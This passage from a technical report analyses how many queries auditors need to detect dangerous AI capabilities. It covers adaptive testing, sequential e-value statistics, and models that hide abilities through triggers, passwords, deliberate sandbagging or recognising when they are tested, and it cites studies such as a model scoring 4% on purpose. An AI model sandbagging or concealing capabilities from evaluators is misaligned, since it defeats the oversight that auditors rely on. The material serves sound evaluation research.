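For some objects the possible saving is much smaller. In the dense-graph model, each query checks whether an edge connects two given vertices. *A Nearly-Quadratic Gap Between Adaptive and Non-Adaptive Property Testers* (Hurwitz, 2011) explains why adaptivity saves at most a quadratic factor in this model. A procedure with q queries involves at most 2q vertices, and a graph property doesn't depend on the vertices' names. A non-adaptive tester can therefore pick 2q vertices at random, query all q(2q − 1) pairs, which is fewer than 2q² queries, and replay the adaptive procedure on the results.

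Hurwitz also constructs properties for which the gap is nearly this large. The adaptive tester finds some neighbours of a vertex and then concentrates its queries on them. The non-adaptive tester fixes its queries before it finds any neighbours, so it has to query enough random pairs to find several related vertices by chance.

### What it saves for particular properties

The table compares the two kinds of tester on well-studied properties. A k-junta is a function that depends on at most k of its n input bits. A function is monotone if changing an input bit from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. A threshold function outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its input bits reaches some threshold, and it is regular if no single weight is large compared with the rest. The entries leave out constants, minor logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε.

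| Property | Adaptive queries | Non-adaptive queries |
|---|---|---|
| Linear function | No saving | Independent of n |
| k-junta, all inputs weighted equally | k | k^(3/2) |
| k-junta, unknown distribution | At most k² | At least 2^(k/3) |
| Monotone, any function | At least n^(1/2 − c) for every constant c > 0 | √n |
| Monotone, regular threshold function | log n | About √n |
| Connected graph with few edges per vertex | Independent of n | At least √n |

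The gain often comes from binary search. Suppose a tester has found an input x with f(x) = 0 and an input y with f(y) = 1, and the two differ in 1,024 positions. At least one of those positions must affect the output, and the tester can find one as follows:

1. Copy half of the differing positions from y into x, and query the result.
2. If the answer is 1, put the new input in place of y. If it is 0, put it in place of x.
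3. Repeat until the two inputs differ in only one position.

The two inputs always give different answers, and each query halves the number of positions in which they differ, so ten queries are enough. The last pair differs in only one position, so f must depend on that position. To be sure of finding such a pair, a non-adaptive tester following the same route from x to y would have to query all 1,023 inputs along the way, which is exactly the limit of 2^10 − 1.

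In *Distribution-free Junta Testing*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) use this search repeatedly. Their simpler tester draws an input from the unknown distribution and flips a random selection of the bits that it hasn't yet shown to matter. If the answer changes, a binary search finds a new relevant bit. The tester rejects once it has found k + 1 relevant bits, which prove that the function depends on more than k. This takes on the order of k/ε + k log n queries. Their main tester searches over blocks of bits instead of single bits, which removes n from the count.

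A non-adaptive tester can't build on its discoveries in this way. In the proof of the lower bound, k hidden bits divide the inputs into 2^k groups, and the tester has to find two inputs in the same group with different answers. Without knowing which bits define the groups, it is unlikely to find such a pair in 2^(k/3) queries. For k = 60, that is about a million, compared with 3,600 for k². When all inputs count equally, the gap is far smaller, a factor of about √k in the 2017 result by Chen and colleagues, or roughly 8 for k = 60.

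Belovs and Blais (2018), in *A Polynomial Lower Bound for Testing Monotonicity*, apply binary search to threshold functions. The basic tester queries random pairs of inputs until it finds two with different outputs, then searches between those inputs for a single bit that changes the output. It accepts if changing that bit from 0 to 1 raises the output. A regular threshold function that is far from monotone has so much negative weight that the search often ends at a bit where this change lowers the output. Other researchers later found an adaptive tester that works for all threshold functions and has a query count that grows only as a power of log n.

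In general, adaptivity saves almost nothing when testing whether a Boolean function is monotone. The best known tester is non-adaptive and uses about √n queries for a function with n input bits, but for years researchers couldn't rule out an adaptive one that used only log n. Belovs and Blais raised the lower bound for adaptive testers to about n^(1/4), and later work raised it to n^(1/3). *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^{1/2} queries* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, November 2025) raised it to n^(1/2 − c) for every constant c > 0. For a million input bits and ignoring constants, the lower bound rose from about 20 queries to 32, then 100, then nearly 1,000.

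The 2025 bound applied only to functions whose distance from monotone shrinks as c approaches zero. A month later, *A Distance Amplification Lemma for Monotonicity* (Minzer, 2025) extended it to a fixed distance by converting a function that is a small distance from monotone into one that is much further away.

The functions in the 2025 proof show why earlier answers help so little. They divide a share of the inputs that doesn't shrink as n grows into an enormous number of cells. In the monotone functions, the output is constant within each cell. In the others, the output within each cell equals either one secret bit of the input or its inverse, and the secret bit is the same for every cell. A tester can distinguish the two kinds of function only by querying two inputs in the same cell that differ in the secret bit. Flipping many more than √n bits at once usually produces an input outside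 the cell, so covering all n bits takes close to √n queries. An adaptive tester can learn which bits it can flip without leaving the cell and then flip more at once, but Chen and colleagues arrange the cells in several levels, which removes nearly all of that advantage.

### Adaptive queries in batches

Canonne and Gur also consider testers that send queries in batches, choosing each batch based on the answers to earlier ones. This keeps some of the speed of parallel queries. For the binary search over 1,024 positions, a few batches are almost as good as a fully adaptive search.

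| Batches | Queries in each batch | Total queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

With two batches, the first 31 queries divide the route into 32 equal stretches, and the second 31 divide a stretch whose ends give different answers. If each run takes five hours and the auditor can run 31 at once, the two batches take 10 hours, compared with 50 for the fully adaptive search.

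Some problems don't allow this compromise. Canonne and Gur construct properties in which each answer gives the location of the next query, so a tester has to follow a chain of k pointers. A tester with k rounds of adaptivity needs only slightly more than k queries, but one with k − 1 rounds needs a number proportional to n, the length of the list of pointers.

### When earlier answers reveal nothing

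Binary search has to start from two inputs with different answers, but an auditor looking for a hidden capability may have only failures. Suppose each input is in the trigger set with probability ε, independently of all other inputs, and the model replies as a harmless model would on inputs outside the set. Adaptivity then can't help, for the same reason as with the hidden interval. Until a query hits the trigger set, the auditor sees only a harmless model's replies, so it chooses the same queries it would choose for that model. Each of those m queries is in the trigger set with probability ε, so the chance that at least one is in the set is at most the sum of these probabilities, mε.

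If the auditor or the model makes random choices, the argument holds for each possible outcome of those choices. For m different queries, the exact probability of a hit is 1 − (1 − ε)^m, the same as for random sampling. When ε is 0.1%, 100 queries have less than a 10% chance of a hit, and reaching a 95% chance takes 2,995 queries, even if the auditor chooses each one in light of earlier answers.

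Vishal Srivastava turns this argument into a theorem in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, published in February 2026. In the paper, a polynomial with m random coefficients assigns each input a number between 0 and 1, and the inputs with numbers below ε form the trigger set. The numbers for any m inputs are independent, which is all the argument requires. Because a formula defines the trigger set, a model could have one without storing a long list of inputs.

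The theorem concerns an auditor who makes at most m adaptive queries and then estimates the model's average harm in deployment. For at least one model in the class, the expected error is at least

(εL/4)(1 − mε),

where L is the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and other inputs. If L is 1, ε is 0.1% and m is 100, the error is at least 0.0225 percentage points. This is a weak limit in absolute terms. It never exceeds a quarter of εL, and it falls to zero when m reaches 1/ε.

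The result also applies only to random trigger sets. The expected share of deployment inputs in such a set is also ε, however much deployment differs from testing. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a trigger that is rare in tests but common in use. Srivastava has a separate argument for that case, based on cryptography. The proof also assumes that deployment includes far more inputs than the auditor can query, since otherwise the auditor could query them all.

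Srivastava leaves open how small the error can become with many more than 1/ε queries, and whether adaptive auditors do better than random sampling on less adversarial classes of models. An auditor could try to guess the trigger in a real model, since whoever planted it might have chosen a phrase, a date or a topic. The auditor can write these guesses down in advance, so they improve a fixed list of queries as much as they improve an adaptive search.

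### What an audit's answers reveal

The same reasoning covers any search for a first success in which the auditor sees only whether each run succeeded. Every run before the first success fails, so the auditor could have listed the queries in advance. Choosing them adaptively therefore doesn't reduce the count, whatever the class of models.

Choosing each query in light of earlier answers saves queries only if the auditor learns more from each run than pass or fail. Suppose an attack has five steps, and exactly one of ten hints works at each step. An auditor who can see where each run stopped can find the right hint for the first step, keep it, and move on to the second. This takes at most 50 runs. An auditor who sees only that the attack failed may have to try all 100,000 combinations. A fixed list that is certain to include the right combination also needs all 100,000, so the saving depends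 on both seeing the progress and acting on it. With a real model, the auditor would have to try each hint several times, because the same hint can work on one run and fail on the next.

The UK institute's count of steps completed on The Last Ones is information of this kind. If most of a model's runs stop at the same step, the auditor can use the next runs to try prompts or tools for that step. A success then shows what the model can do with that help, which matters if an attacker could supply it too. The share of successes in such a search doesn't estimate the model's success rate on any fixed mix of tasks, because the auditor chose later runs that seemed more likely to succeed.

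Even without separate steps, a score can guide the search. Eshra and colleagues could search for extremely long answers by keeping the best prompts and varying them, because they could compare answers by length even when none was close to extreme. But if a model refuses fifty versions of a request in the same words, the auditor has no such score and can't tell which version came closest to working, or whether the model has the knowledge at all.

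A convincing failure can be worse than a refusal because it misleads the auditor about what to test next. If a sandbagging model always makes a plausible mistake at the third step, the auditor may use the remaining runs on a step the model could already complete.

### Adaptive benchmarks

Researchers have also tried adaptive testing on benchmarks, where they can learn from the results of many earlier models. The usual method is item response theory, a statistical approach from human testing. As *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains, it takes into account that some questions are harder than others, and that some separate strong test takers from weak ones more sharply. A common version gives each model an ability θ, and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination v. The probability that the model passes the question is

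P = 1/(1 + exp(−v(θ − b))).

A question provides v²P(1 − P) units of information about θ, where P is the model's chance of passing, so it is most informative when that chance is 50%. With v = 2, a question that the model passes half the time provides 1 unit, and one that it passes 99% of the time provides about 0.04. It would take about 25 different questions as easy as the second to provide as much information as the first. An adaptive test starts with a guess at θ, asks the most informative question for that value, updates the guess and repeats.

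Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tested adaptive question selection on six safety benchmarks. They measured how well a short test reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of models that they hadn't used to estimate the questions' difficulty and discrimination. The table gives the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings. Both the adaptive and fixed tests use results from earlier models to select informative questions, but the fixed test uses the same questions for every model.

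| Benchmark | Questions in full | Questions asked | Adaptive | Fixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

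Adaptivity accounts for little of the 99.9% reduction from 5,694 questions to six. A fixed set of six did almost as well, and with 38 questions, random selection reached 0.93, compared with 0.94 for the adaptive test. Of the six benchmarks, the closest to a test for a dangerous capability is the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. On that benchmark, 78 adaptive questions did only slightly better than 78 random ones. On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 questions, while the adaptive test hadn't reached it after 3,000.

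Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found a similar pattern across eight benchmarks and up to 192 models. On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptive questions estimated a model's full score with 18–34% less error than ten random ones, and cost 97–99% less than the full test. With 25 questions, the advantage fell to 4–21%. With 50, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

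Adaptive tests also have practical drawbacks. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, notes that sequential rounds take longer and that different models answer different questions, which makes their results harder to compare.

A few answers can replace hundreds only if a few underlying abilities determine a model's performance on all the questions. Spagliardi and colleagues assume a single ability for each benchmark, but acknowledge that a model might resist direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to instructions hidden in the material it reads. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variance in models' abilities across their eight benchmarks. Three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. The assumption that a few abilities determine performance restricts the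 class of models, much as assuming that a function is linear restricts the class of functions, and a model with a hidden trigger can violate it.

The theory offers a partial check, because a model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones has an improbable pattern of answers whatever its ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used system prompts to make models extremely cautious on HarmBench, and set the check to flag 10% of ordinary models. It caught 97% of runs in which the caution depended on a trigger phrase and 90% of those in which it applied to one category of harm. But it caught only 35% of runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because uniform caution looks like a different level of ability. The check also cannot detect trigger-dependent caution if none of the questions contains the trigger. The researchers tested only prompted models, and caution trained into a model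 might be harder to catch.

Tests built from earlier models' results have a further problem when an audit is looking for a new capability. If every earlier model failed a task, their results can't be used to estimate how difficult it is or how well it separates one model from another. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues remove such questions before fitting their statistical model. No model had completed The Last Ones until Claude Mythos Preview did, so a test built this way from earlier models' results would have left it out.

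## Can an auditor search freely and stop early without raising false alarms?

Red-teamers usually choose each test after seeing the last result and stop when they find something. This can save queries, but it can also make chance results look like discoveries.

An ordinary significance test assumes that the auditor fixed the number of runs in advance. It gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose a model succeeds on exactly 2% of runs, and the null hypothesis is that its rate is at most 2%. The auditor calculates a p-value after every run and stops as soon as it is below 5%. The auditor would therefore stop after one success in the first two runs, two in the first 18, or three in the first 41. Each check on its own has less than a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of a false alarm by run 41 is 10%,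 and it keeps rising with more runs.

*Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) explains that someone who keeps checking whether their results are significant will typically reject a true null hypothesis eventually. The practice is common in science. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

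### Two null hypotheses

When the auditor also chooses the inputs adaptively, it's unclear which hypothesis the audit tests. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing two hypotheses at once. It defines a failure mode as a group containing at least a fraction ε of all inputs, on which the model's average score is below some threshold.

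- The model's null hypothesis is that no failure mode exists.
- The auditor's null hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will find one. More exactly, from some run within a budget of m runs onward, every group the strategy selects is a failure mode.

In each run, the auditor chooses a group based on earlier results, draws a random input from it and scores the model's answer. The model's null is that no failure mode exists, and rejecting it means reporting one. The auditor's null is that the strategy settles on a failure mode, and rejecting it means that the model has passed this audit. The two nulls can't both be true, because no strategy can settle on a failure mode that doesn't exist, but they are both false if a failure mode exists and the strategy misses it.

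An auditor testing for a dangerous capability is looking for successes, so the inequalities reverse. The null hypothesis becomes that the model's success rate is at most an acceptable rate p₀ on every group of tasks that makes up at least a share ε of the test distribution.

### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

To test this claim, the auditor can start with an imaginary dollar and bet against the null before each run, staking everything won so far. The odds are set so that no bet makes money on average if the null is true. The auditor's wealth is then an e-process, which is any running score that is never negative and averages at most 1 under the null, no matter when the auditor stops.

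Suppose the auditor bets that the success rate is p₁, which is higher than p₀. A success multiplies the wealth by p₁/p₀, and a failure multiplies it by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀). The average multiplier is p₁ + (1 − p₁) = 1 if the true rate is p₀, and below 1 if the true rate is lower.

The auditor reports the capability if the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 when α is 5%. If the null is true, the probability that this ever happens is at most α:

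1. Suppose the auditor stops when the wealth first reaches 1/α, or at some final run if it hasn't reached it by then.
2. No bet makes money on average, so the average wealth on stopping is at most 1.
3. The wealth is never negative, so this average is at least 1/α times the probability of reaching 1/α.
4. That probability is therefore at most α. This holds however late the final run is, so it also holds for an audit with no time limit.

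This result is called Ville's inequality. It applies whatever the auditor's reason for stopping, because the auditor can stop with a wealth of 1/α or more only if the wealth has reached that level.

The auditor can also choose where to look next, because the argument needs only that the next bet is not favourable, given everything seen so far. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan, 2026) proves this for an experimenter who chooses among several sources of data, when the null is that none of them shows the effect. In an audit, the sources could be elicitation methods. *Demonstration Experiments* (Imbens, Masoero and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point, that no sampling strategy can "win against" the null.

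The auditor must still fix each bet before seeing the result and draw each task at random from a large enough group. Suppose each group must contain at least 5% of all tasks (ε), and the null allows a success rate of up to 2% (p₀) in any such group. A model that always solves 0.1% of tasks and never solves the rest satisfies the null, because those tasks make up at most 2% of any allowed group. But an auditor who kept repeating one of them would win every bet and raise a false alarm.

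### A worked example

Suppose the acceptable success rate is 2% and the auditor bets on 20%. Each success multiplies the wealth by 0.2/0.02 = 10, and each failure by 0.8/0.98, or about 0.82. Two successes and seven failures give a wealth of about 24, which passes the threshold of 20. An eighth failure before the second success would leave the wealth at 19.7, just below the threshold.

| Successes | Number of runs within which they pass the threshold |
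|---|---|
| 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 4 | 34 |

If the true rate is 2%, the chance of a false alarm is 1.3% within nine runs and about 2% over an unlimited audit. Both figures are below the permitted 5% because a success usually raises the wealth well above 20. If the true rate is 20%, the auditor has a 56% chance of reporting the capability within nine runs, and takes about 13 runs on average. A plan with a fixed number of runs needs 30 to keep the chances of a false alarm and of a miss each below 5%.

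Ramdas and Wang give a similar comparison for telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time. The best fixed-length test takes 280 flips for a 5% risk of each type of error. A sequential test that also stops when the wealth falls to 0.05 takes about 138 flips on average if the coin is fair and 139 if it is biased.

A bet on a 20% rate gains wealth in the long run only if the true rate is above about 8%. At a true rate of 5%, the wealth tends to shrink even though the null is false. Zhou and colleagues therefore also test a version that adjusts the bet to the results so far.

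A long search can also use up the wealth before the auditor finds anything. After 50 failures, the wealth in the example is about 0.00004, and the auditor would need seven successes in the next 11 runs to reach 20. To address this, Zhou and colleagues divide the initial dollar into stakes that start at different runs. With 100 equal stakes, one starting at each of the first 100 runs, four successes in those 11 runs would be enough. The auditor can also choose not to bet on exploratory runs, as long as they decide before seeing the result.

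### How the method performed

Zhou and colleagues first tested the method on 448 graduate-level science questions, simulating whether a model answered each one correctly. They defined a failure mode as a group of at least 5% of the questions with accuracy below 85%. The simulated model had either no weakness or a weakness in chemistry that was large (25–40% accuracy), medium (50–75%) or small (60–77%). Each audit had a budget m of 40 and could use up to 250 questions. They repeated each setting 100 times.

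The adaptive auditor used small neural networks to predict which questions the model would get wrong, and retrained them after every answer. It found the weakness much more often than auditors that fixed their sampling plans in advance. The most powerful test combined adjustable bets with stakes that started at different times.

According to the paper, an audit can sometimes reach a conclusion with as few as 20 observations. In this experiment, the figure of 15 to 25 questions comes from an auditor who already knew where the weakness was, so it shows what an ideal search could achieve. The weakness was also easy to locate because chemistry made up 42% of the questions. A dangerous capability might appear on a much smaller share of tasks.

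No test found a failure mode in the model that had none. This is limited support for the method, because that model's chemistry accuracy was 92–96%, well above the threshold. A model right at the threshold would cause more false alarms, though Ville's inequality still limits their rate to 5%.

The second experiment used real errors. A language model had extracted information in 28 categories about patients' social circumstances, such as housing, from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in the worst category. The researchers set the threshold at 83%, and 11 categories fell below it. Over 40 repeats, the same combination of adjustable bets and staggered stakes again did best, except for an auditor that already knew which categories were weak. The adaptive auditor learned to sample the weak categories more often, with a rank correlation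 of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled.

### What passing the audit shows

Passing shows that this strategy did not settle on a failure mode within its budget. Strictly, it shows only that at least one group the auditor selected after the budget ran out was not a failure mode. In the first experiment, the auditors with fixed plans often passed models that had a serious weakness. Zhou and colleagues note that these results are mathematically correct, because the models did pass those audits, but readers could mistake them for evidence that the models were robust.

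A pass supports a claim about the model only if the search strategy would find a failure mode whenever one exists. The paper calls such a strategy asymptotically consistent and proves that, when an auditor uses one, the two null hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows. Random sampling combined with a suitable learning algorithm can meet this condition. But the condition only guarantees what happens eventually, so it doesn't show that 40 runs, or even 40,000, are enough.

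The budget also limits how early a model can pass. Under the auditor's null hypothesis, the strategy may need up to m runs to find a failure mode, so early runs that find none don't contradict it. Zhou and colleagues prove that before run m, no valid test can pass a deserving model with probability greater than α. After that, the auditor bets against the strategy's success.

For a dangerous capability with an acceptable rate of 2%, passing takes far more runs than raising an alarm. If the auditor bets that the model never succeeds, each failure multiplies the wealth by 1/0.98, so the wealth reaches 20 after 149 failures in a row, the same as the fixed count for ruling out a rate of 2%. Ramdas and colleagues advise against such bets because a single success would reduce the wealth to zero, and no later evidence could restore it. Betting on a rate of 0.5% instead leaves a quarter of the wealth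 after a success, but reaching 20 then takes 198 failures in a row.

Neither null is about the model's average success rate. The auditor can test an average while sampling suspicious inputs more often, but has to reweight the results, as when domains share tasks. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) does this with a betting test that also stops when the wealth reaches 1/α. Inputs that the auditor rarely draws get large weights, so the bets have to be small enough that one bad result can't make the wealth negative.

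### Repeated audits and other stopping rules

Cen and Alur warn that repeated audits bring back the problem of false alarms, especially when the number of audits isn't known in advance. Twenty independent audits with a 5% risk each have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Betting offers a simple correction, because the average of several e-processes is also an e-process, even if they depend on one another. The auditor can divide one dollar equally among the 20 audits and report a capability only when the total reaches $20. A single audit can reach that total by multiplying its share by 400, which takes three successes within seven runs in the example above. If the number of audits is unknown, the first can receive half the dollar, the second a quarter, and so on.

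Some auditors want to stop early because their estimate is precise enough, not because they have found something. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing when a Bayesian credible interval becomes narrow enough. This interval is a range that contains the true rate with a stated probability, given the data and a prior. In nine validation settings, the tool would have saved 57–97% of about 2,000 planned runs while changing the average score by at most 2.2 percentage points.

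This rule could stop too soon when a capability is rare, because a short series of failures can make a rate near zero look precisely known. When the estimated rate is below 1%, the tool multiplies the interval's width by five before deciding whether to stop, so meeting a target of five percentage points requires an actual width of one point. None of the nine settings had a rate low enough to trigger this safeguard, which Pilditch tested separately. The tool doesn't guarantee a limit on false alarms. In one simulation, intervals meant to contain the true rate 94% of the time did so about 80% of the time, and Pilditch cautions that choosing test items adaptively may make the stopping decisions invalid.

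### When one success is enough

An auditor doesn't need to correct for searching or stopping early if a single success is indisputable. A model that lacks the capability then has a success rate, p₀, of exactly zero, so the multiplier for a success, p₁/p₀, is infinite. The auditor can try thousands of prompts, follow every promising lead and stop at the first success without risking a false alarm.

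The correction matters when one success isn't decisive, for example when the grader is unreliable, when the audit compares two models, or when a model can answer a multiple-choice question by guessing.

With an imperfect grader, p₀ has to be at least as high as the grader's false-pass rate in every group the auditor might select. Matching an overall false-pass rate of 2% isn't enough, because the grader might still wrongly pass half the answers in one style. An auditor who follows the apparent successes will then concentrate on prompts that produce that style, and grading errors will make the wealth grow quickly even if the model has no dangerous capability.

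## How many queries does it take if the model hides the capability?

A model that hides a capability by deliberately failing most runs at random has a lower success rate, so the auditor needs proportionally more runs to detect it. If the model instead shows the capability only on certain inputs, any number of tests may miss it, because the auditor may never try one of those inputs.

### Random failures and triggers

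Suppose a model can pass a share p of runs but deliberately fails a random share h of those. It then passes a share p(1 − h), so the auditor needs about 1/(1 − h) times as many runs.

Suppose the capability appears only on a trigger set, which makes up a share ε of test inputs. If the model always succeeds on those inputs, the auditor needs about ln(1/η)/ε queries. If it succeeds on only a share p of runs on those inputs, the auditor needs 1/p times as many. The table shows both kinds of hiding for a model with p = 0.3.

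| How the model hides the capability | Success rate on the tests | Runs to detect it with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 30% | 9 |
| Fails 90% of possible successes at random | 3% | 99 |
| Fails 99% of possible successes at random | 0.3% | 998 |
| Shows it on 1 in 10,000 test inputs | 0.003% | 99,857 |
| Shows it on no test inputs | 0 | No number is enough |

The second and third rows assume that each run gives an independent chance of seeing the capability. If the model always hides the capability on the same questions, repeating those questions doesn't help, and the auditor has to write new ones.

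*Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness* (Chaudhary, 2026) gives an idea of how far hiding can lower a success rate. Models took tests in a simulated file system that included a document about the consequences of their scores. One version warned that a score above 50% would lead to unlearning, which is training that removes a skill. Another AI model rewrote this warning up to ten times to make it more effective. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, answered 97.8% of simple arithmetic questions correctly when the document encouraged high scores, and 4% when it contained the rewritten warning. For a 95% chance of at least one correct answer, an auditor would have to ask 74 questions instead of one.

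These were multiple-choice questions, so such a low score is suspicious. With four options, guessing would give about 25%, and a model that scores 4% must be identifying the correct answers and avoiding them. A model that hid the capability better could answer a random quarter of the questions correctly. Its answers would look just like guesses, so no number of these questions would reveal the capability.

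A password is the simplest kind of trigger. A random 40-bit password, such as eight characters from an alphabet of 32, has about 1.1 trillion possible values. An auditor trying them one by one needs about 550 billion guesses on average, which would take 17 years at 1,000 guesses a second. Each extra bit doubles that number. If the password were one of 10,000 common words, the average would be only about 5,000 guesses, so the number of queries depends on how well the auditor can predict the password.

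### A lower bound for auditors who sample

A trigger can also arise by accident. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers test on data with very little snow and a customer then drives in a snowy region. Snow makes up a small share ε of the test inputs but a large share δ of the customer's.

The paper proves how badly an auditor can misjudge such a system. The auditor draws m inputs at random from the test distribution and then estimates the model's average harm in deployment. As before, L is the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and other inputs. For at least one of two models, one safe and one unsafe, the expected error of any estimate is at least

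(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The proof runs as follows:

1. The two models give the same outputs outside the trigger set. Their average harm in deployment differs by at least δL.
2. All m test inputs miss the trigger set with probability at least (1 − ε)^m. When they do, the record looks the same for both models.
3. Suppose a fair coin decides which model the auditor receives. Any guess about which one it is, based on the record, is then wrong with probability at least (1 − ε)^m/2.
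4. Every estimate of harm implies such a guess, because it lies closer to one of the two true values. If the guess is wrong, the estimate is off by at least δL/2.
5. Multiplying the probability in step 3 by the error in step 4 gives the bound.

If triggers make up 0.1% of test inputs and 10% of deployment inputs, and L is 1, the error after 100 queries is at least 2.3 percentage points. After 2,995 queries, the bound falls to about 0.12 percentage points. The bound is somewhat loose. Its constant could be 1/2 instead of 1/4, because when the two models' records are identical, even an estimate midway between their true values is off by δL/2 for each model.

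Srivastava's bound for adaptive auditors has ε where the sampling bound has δ, so it is far lower when triggers are common in use but rare in tests. The sampling bound is strong because it assumes the auditor doesn't choose the inputs and has no information about deployment. It also assumes the two models behave identically outside the trigger set. If the unsafe model differed slightly in tone or length on ordinary inputs, an auditor might be able to tell them apart without finding a trigger.

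### Making tests resemble real use

A trigger can be common in deployment and rare in tests only if the two distributions differ. The total variation distance d between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. The trigger set is one such set, so δ − ε can't exceed d, and therefore

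ε ≥ δ − d.

This holds for every possible trigger, including ones the auditor hasn't thought of. If the model always succeeds on trigger inputs and δ is greater than d, about ln(1/η)/(δ − d) random tests are enough.

Suppose a model shows its hacking skill only when a request arrives through a particular coding app, and that app accounts for 5% of real use. The table shows the smallest share of tests that could contain the trigger and the number of runs that would be enough at that share.

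| Distance between tests and real use (d) | Smallest possible share of triggers in tests (ε) | Runs to detect it with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 0 | No number is certain to be enough |
| 4.9% | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 4% | 1% | 299 |
| 2% | 3% | 99 |
| 0 | 5% | 59 |

At a distance of 5%, an auditor could run a million more tests and still fail to detect the capability. At 4%, 299 runs would give at least a 95% chance of detecting it. Making the tests more realistic can therefore help more than adding queries.

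The inequality is little help against triggers that are rare in real use. If a trigger appears in one real request in a million, it is certain to appear in tests only if d is below one in a million, which no test suite is likely to achieve. For dangerous capabilities, the auditor can compare the tests only with requests from people attempting the dangerous task. Then δ is the share of those requests that contain the trigger, and it can be large even if such people are a tiny fraction of users. But the tests must then resemble attackers' requests, which auditors know less about than ordinary requests.

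The auditor can't measure d directly either. If some method can tell test inputs from real ones, that puts a lower limit on d. If the method fails, another one might still succeed.

### How well models recognise tests

One such method is to ask an AI model. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. They chose up to five questions for each model, such as whether the interaction was serving a real need, and scored each transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test.

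The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a random test transcript gets a higher score than a random real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older models.

An AUROC of A puts a lower limit on d. At any cutoff score, the share of test transcripts above the cutoff can exceed the share of real ones by at most d. Under that restriction, the AUROC can't be higher than 1 − (1 − d)²/2, and rearranging gives

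d ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − A)).

An AUROC of 0.76 therefore implies a distance of at least 0.31, and 0.89 implies at least 0.53. If tests and real use differ as much as these two sets of transcripts, a trigger could appear in half of all real use and never in the tests. The distance is the same whether or not a model can detect it, but a model that recognises tests more accurately can use more of the difference to hide the capability.

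These limits apply to the transcripts in the benchmark, and part of the difference may come from how the researchers assembled them. Agents' work makes up 44% of the real transcripts but 24% of the test transcripts. The real transcripts come from public sources and may not match any company's traffic. The transcripts also include model replies, and Li and colleagues found that which model wrote the replies explained 11% of the variation in scores for real transcripts. On the other hand, a model hiding its awareness of tests could answer the researchers' questions dishonestly, which would make the measured AUROC too low.

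The number of queries needed depends heavily on the choice of test. *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real traffic as a test, compared with 5.1% of simulated traffic that OpenAI had built from real conversations and almost 100% of SWE-Bench, a benchmark of software-repair tasks. Suppose such a model would succeed on 30% of runs, but fails whenever it thinks it is being tested. On the simulated traffic, nine runs would give a 95% chance of at least one success, the same number as without hiding. On a benchmark that the model recognises 99.9% of the time, it would take 9,985 runs.

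Williams and colleagues, who developed the simulation, also report that it came much closer than traditional tests to matching the evaluation awareness seen in real traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method as a new part of the company's pre-release safety review. The similar labelling rates don't prove that the distance is small, because a model could detect a difference that this measurement missed, such as a simulated tool that doesn't behave like the real one. Replayed conversations contain few serious attempts at dangerous tasks, so an auditor still has to write most of those tests and make them convincing.

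A model that recognises tests doesn't necessarily behave differently during them. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment results. A large distance between evaluations and real use makes it possible for a model to hide a capability from tests, but doesn't show how often models do so.

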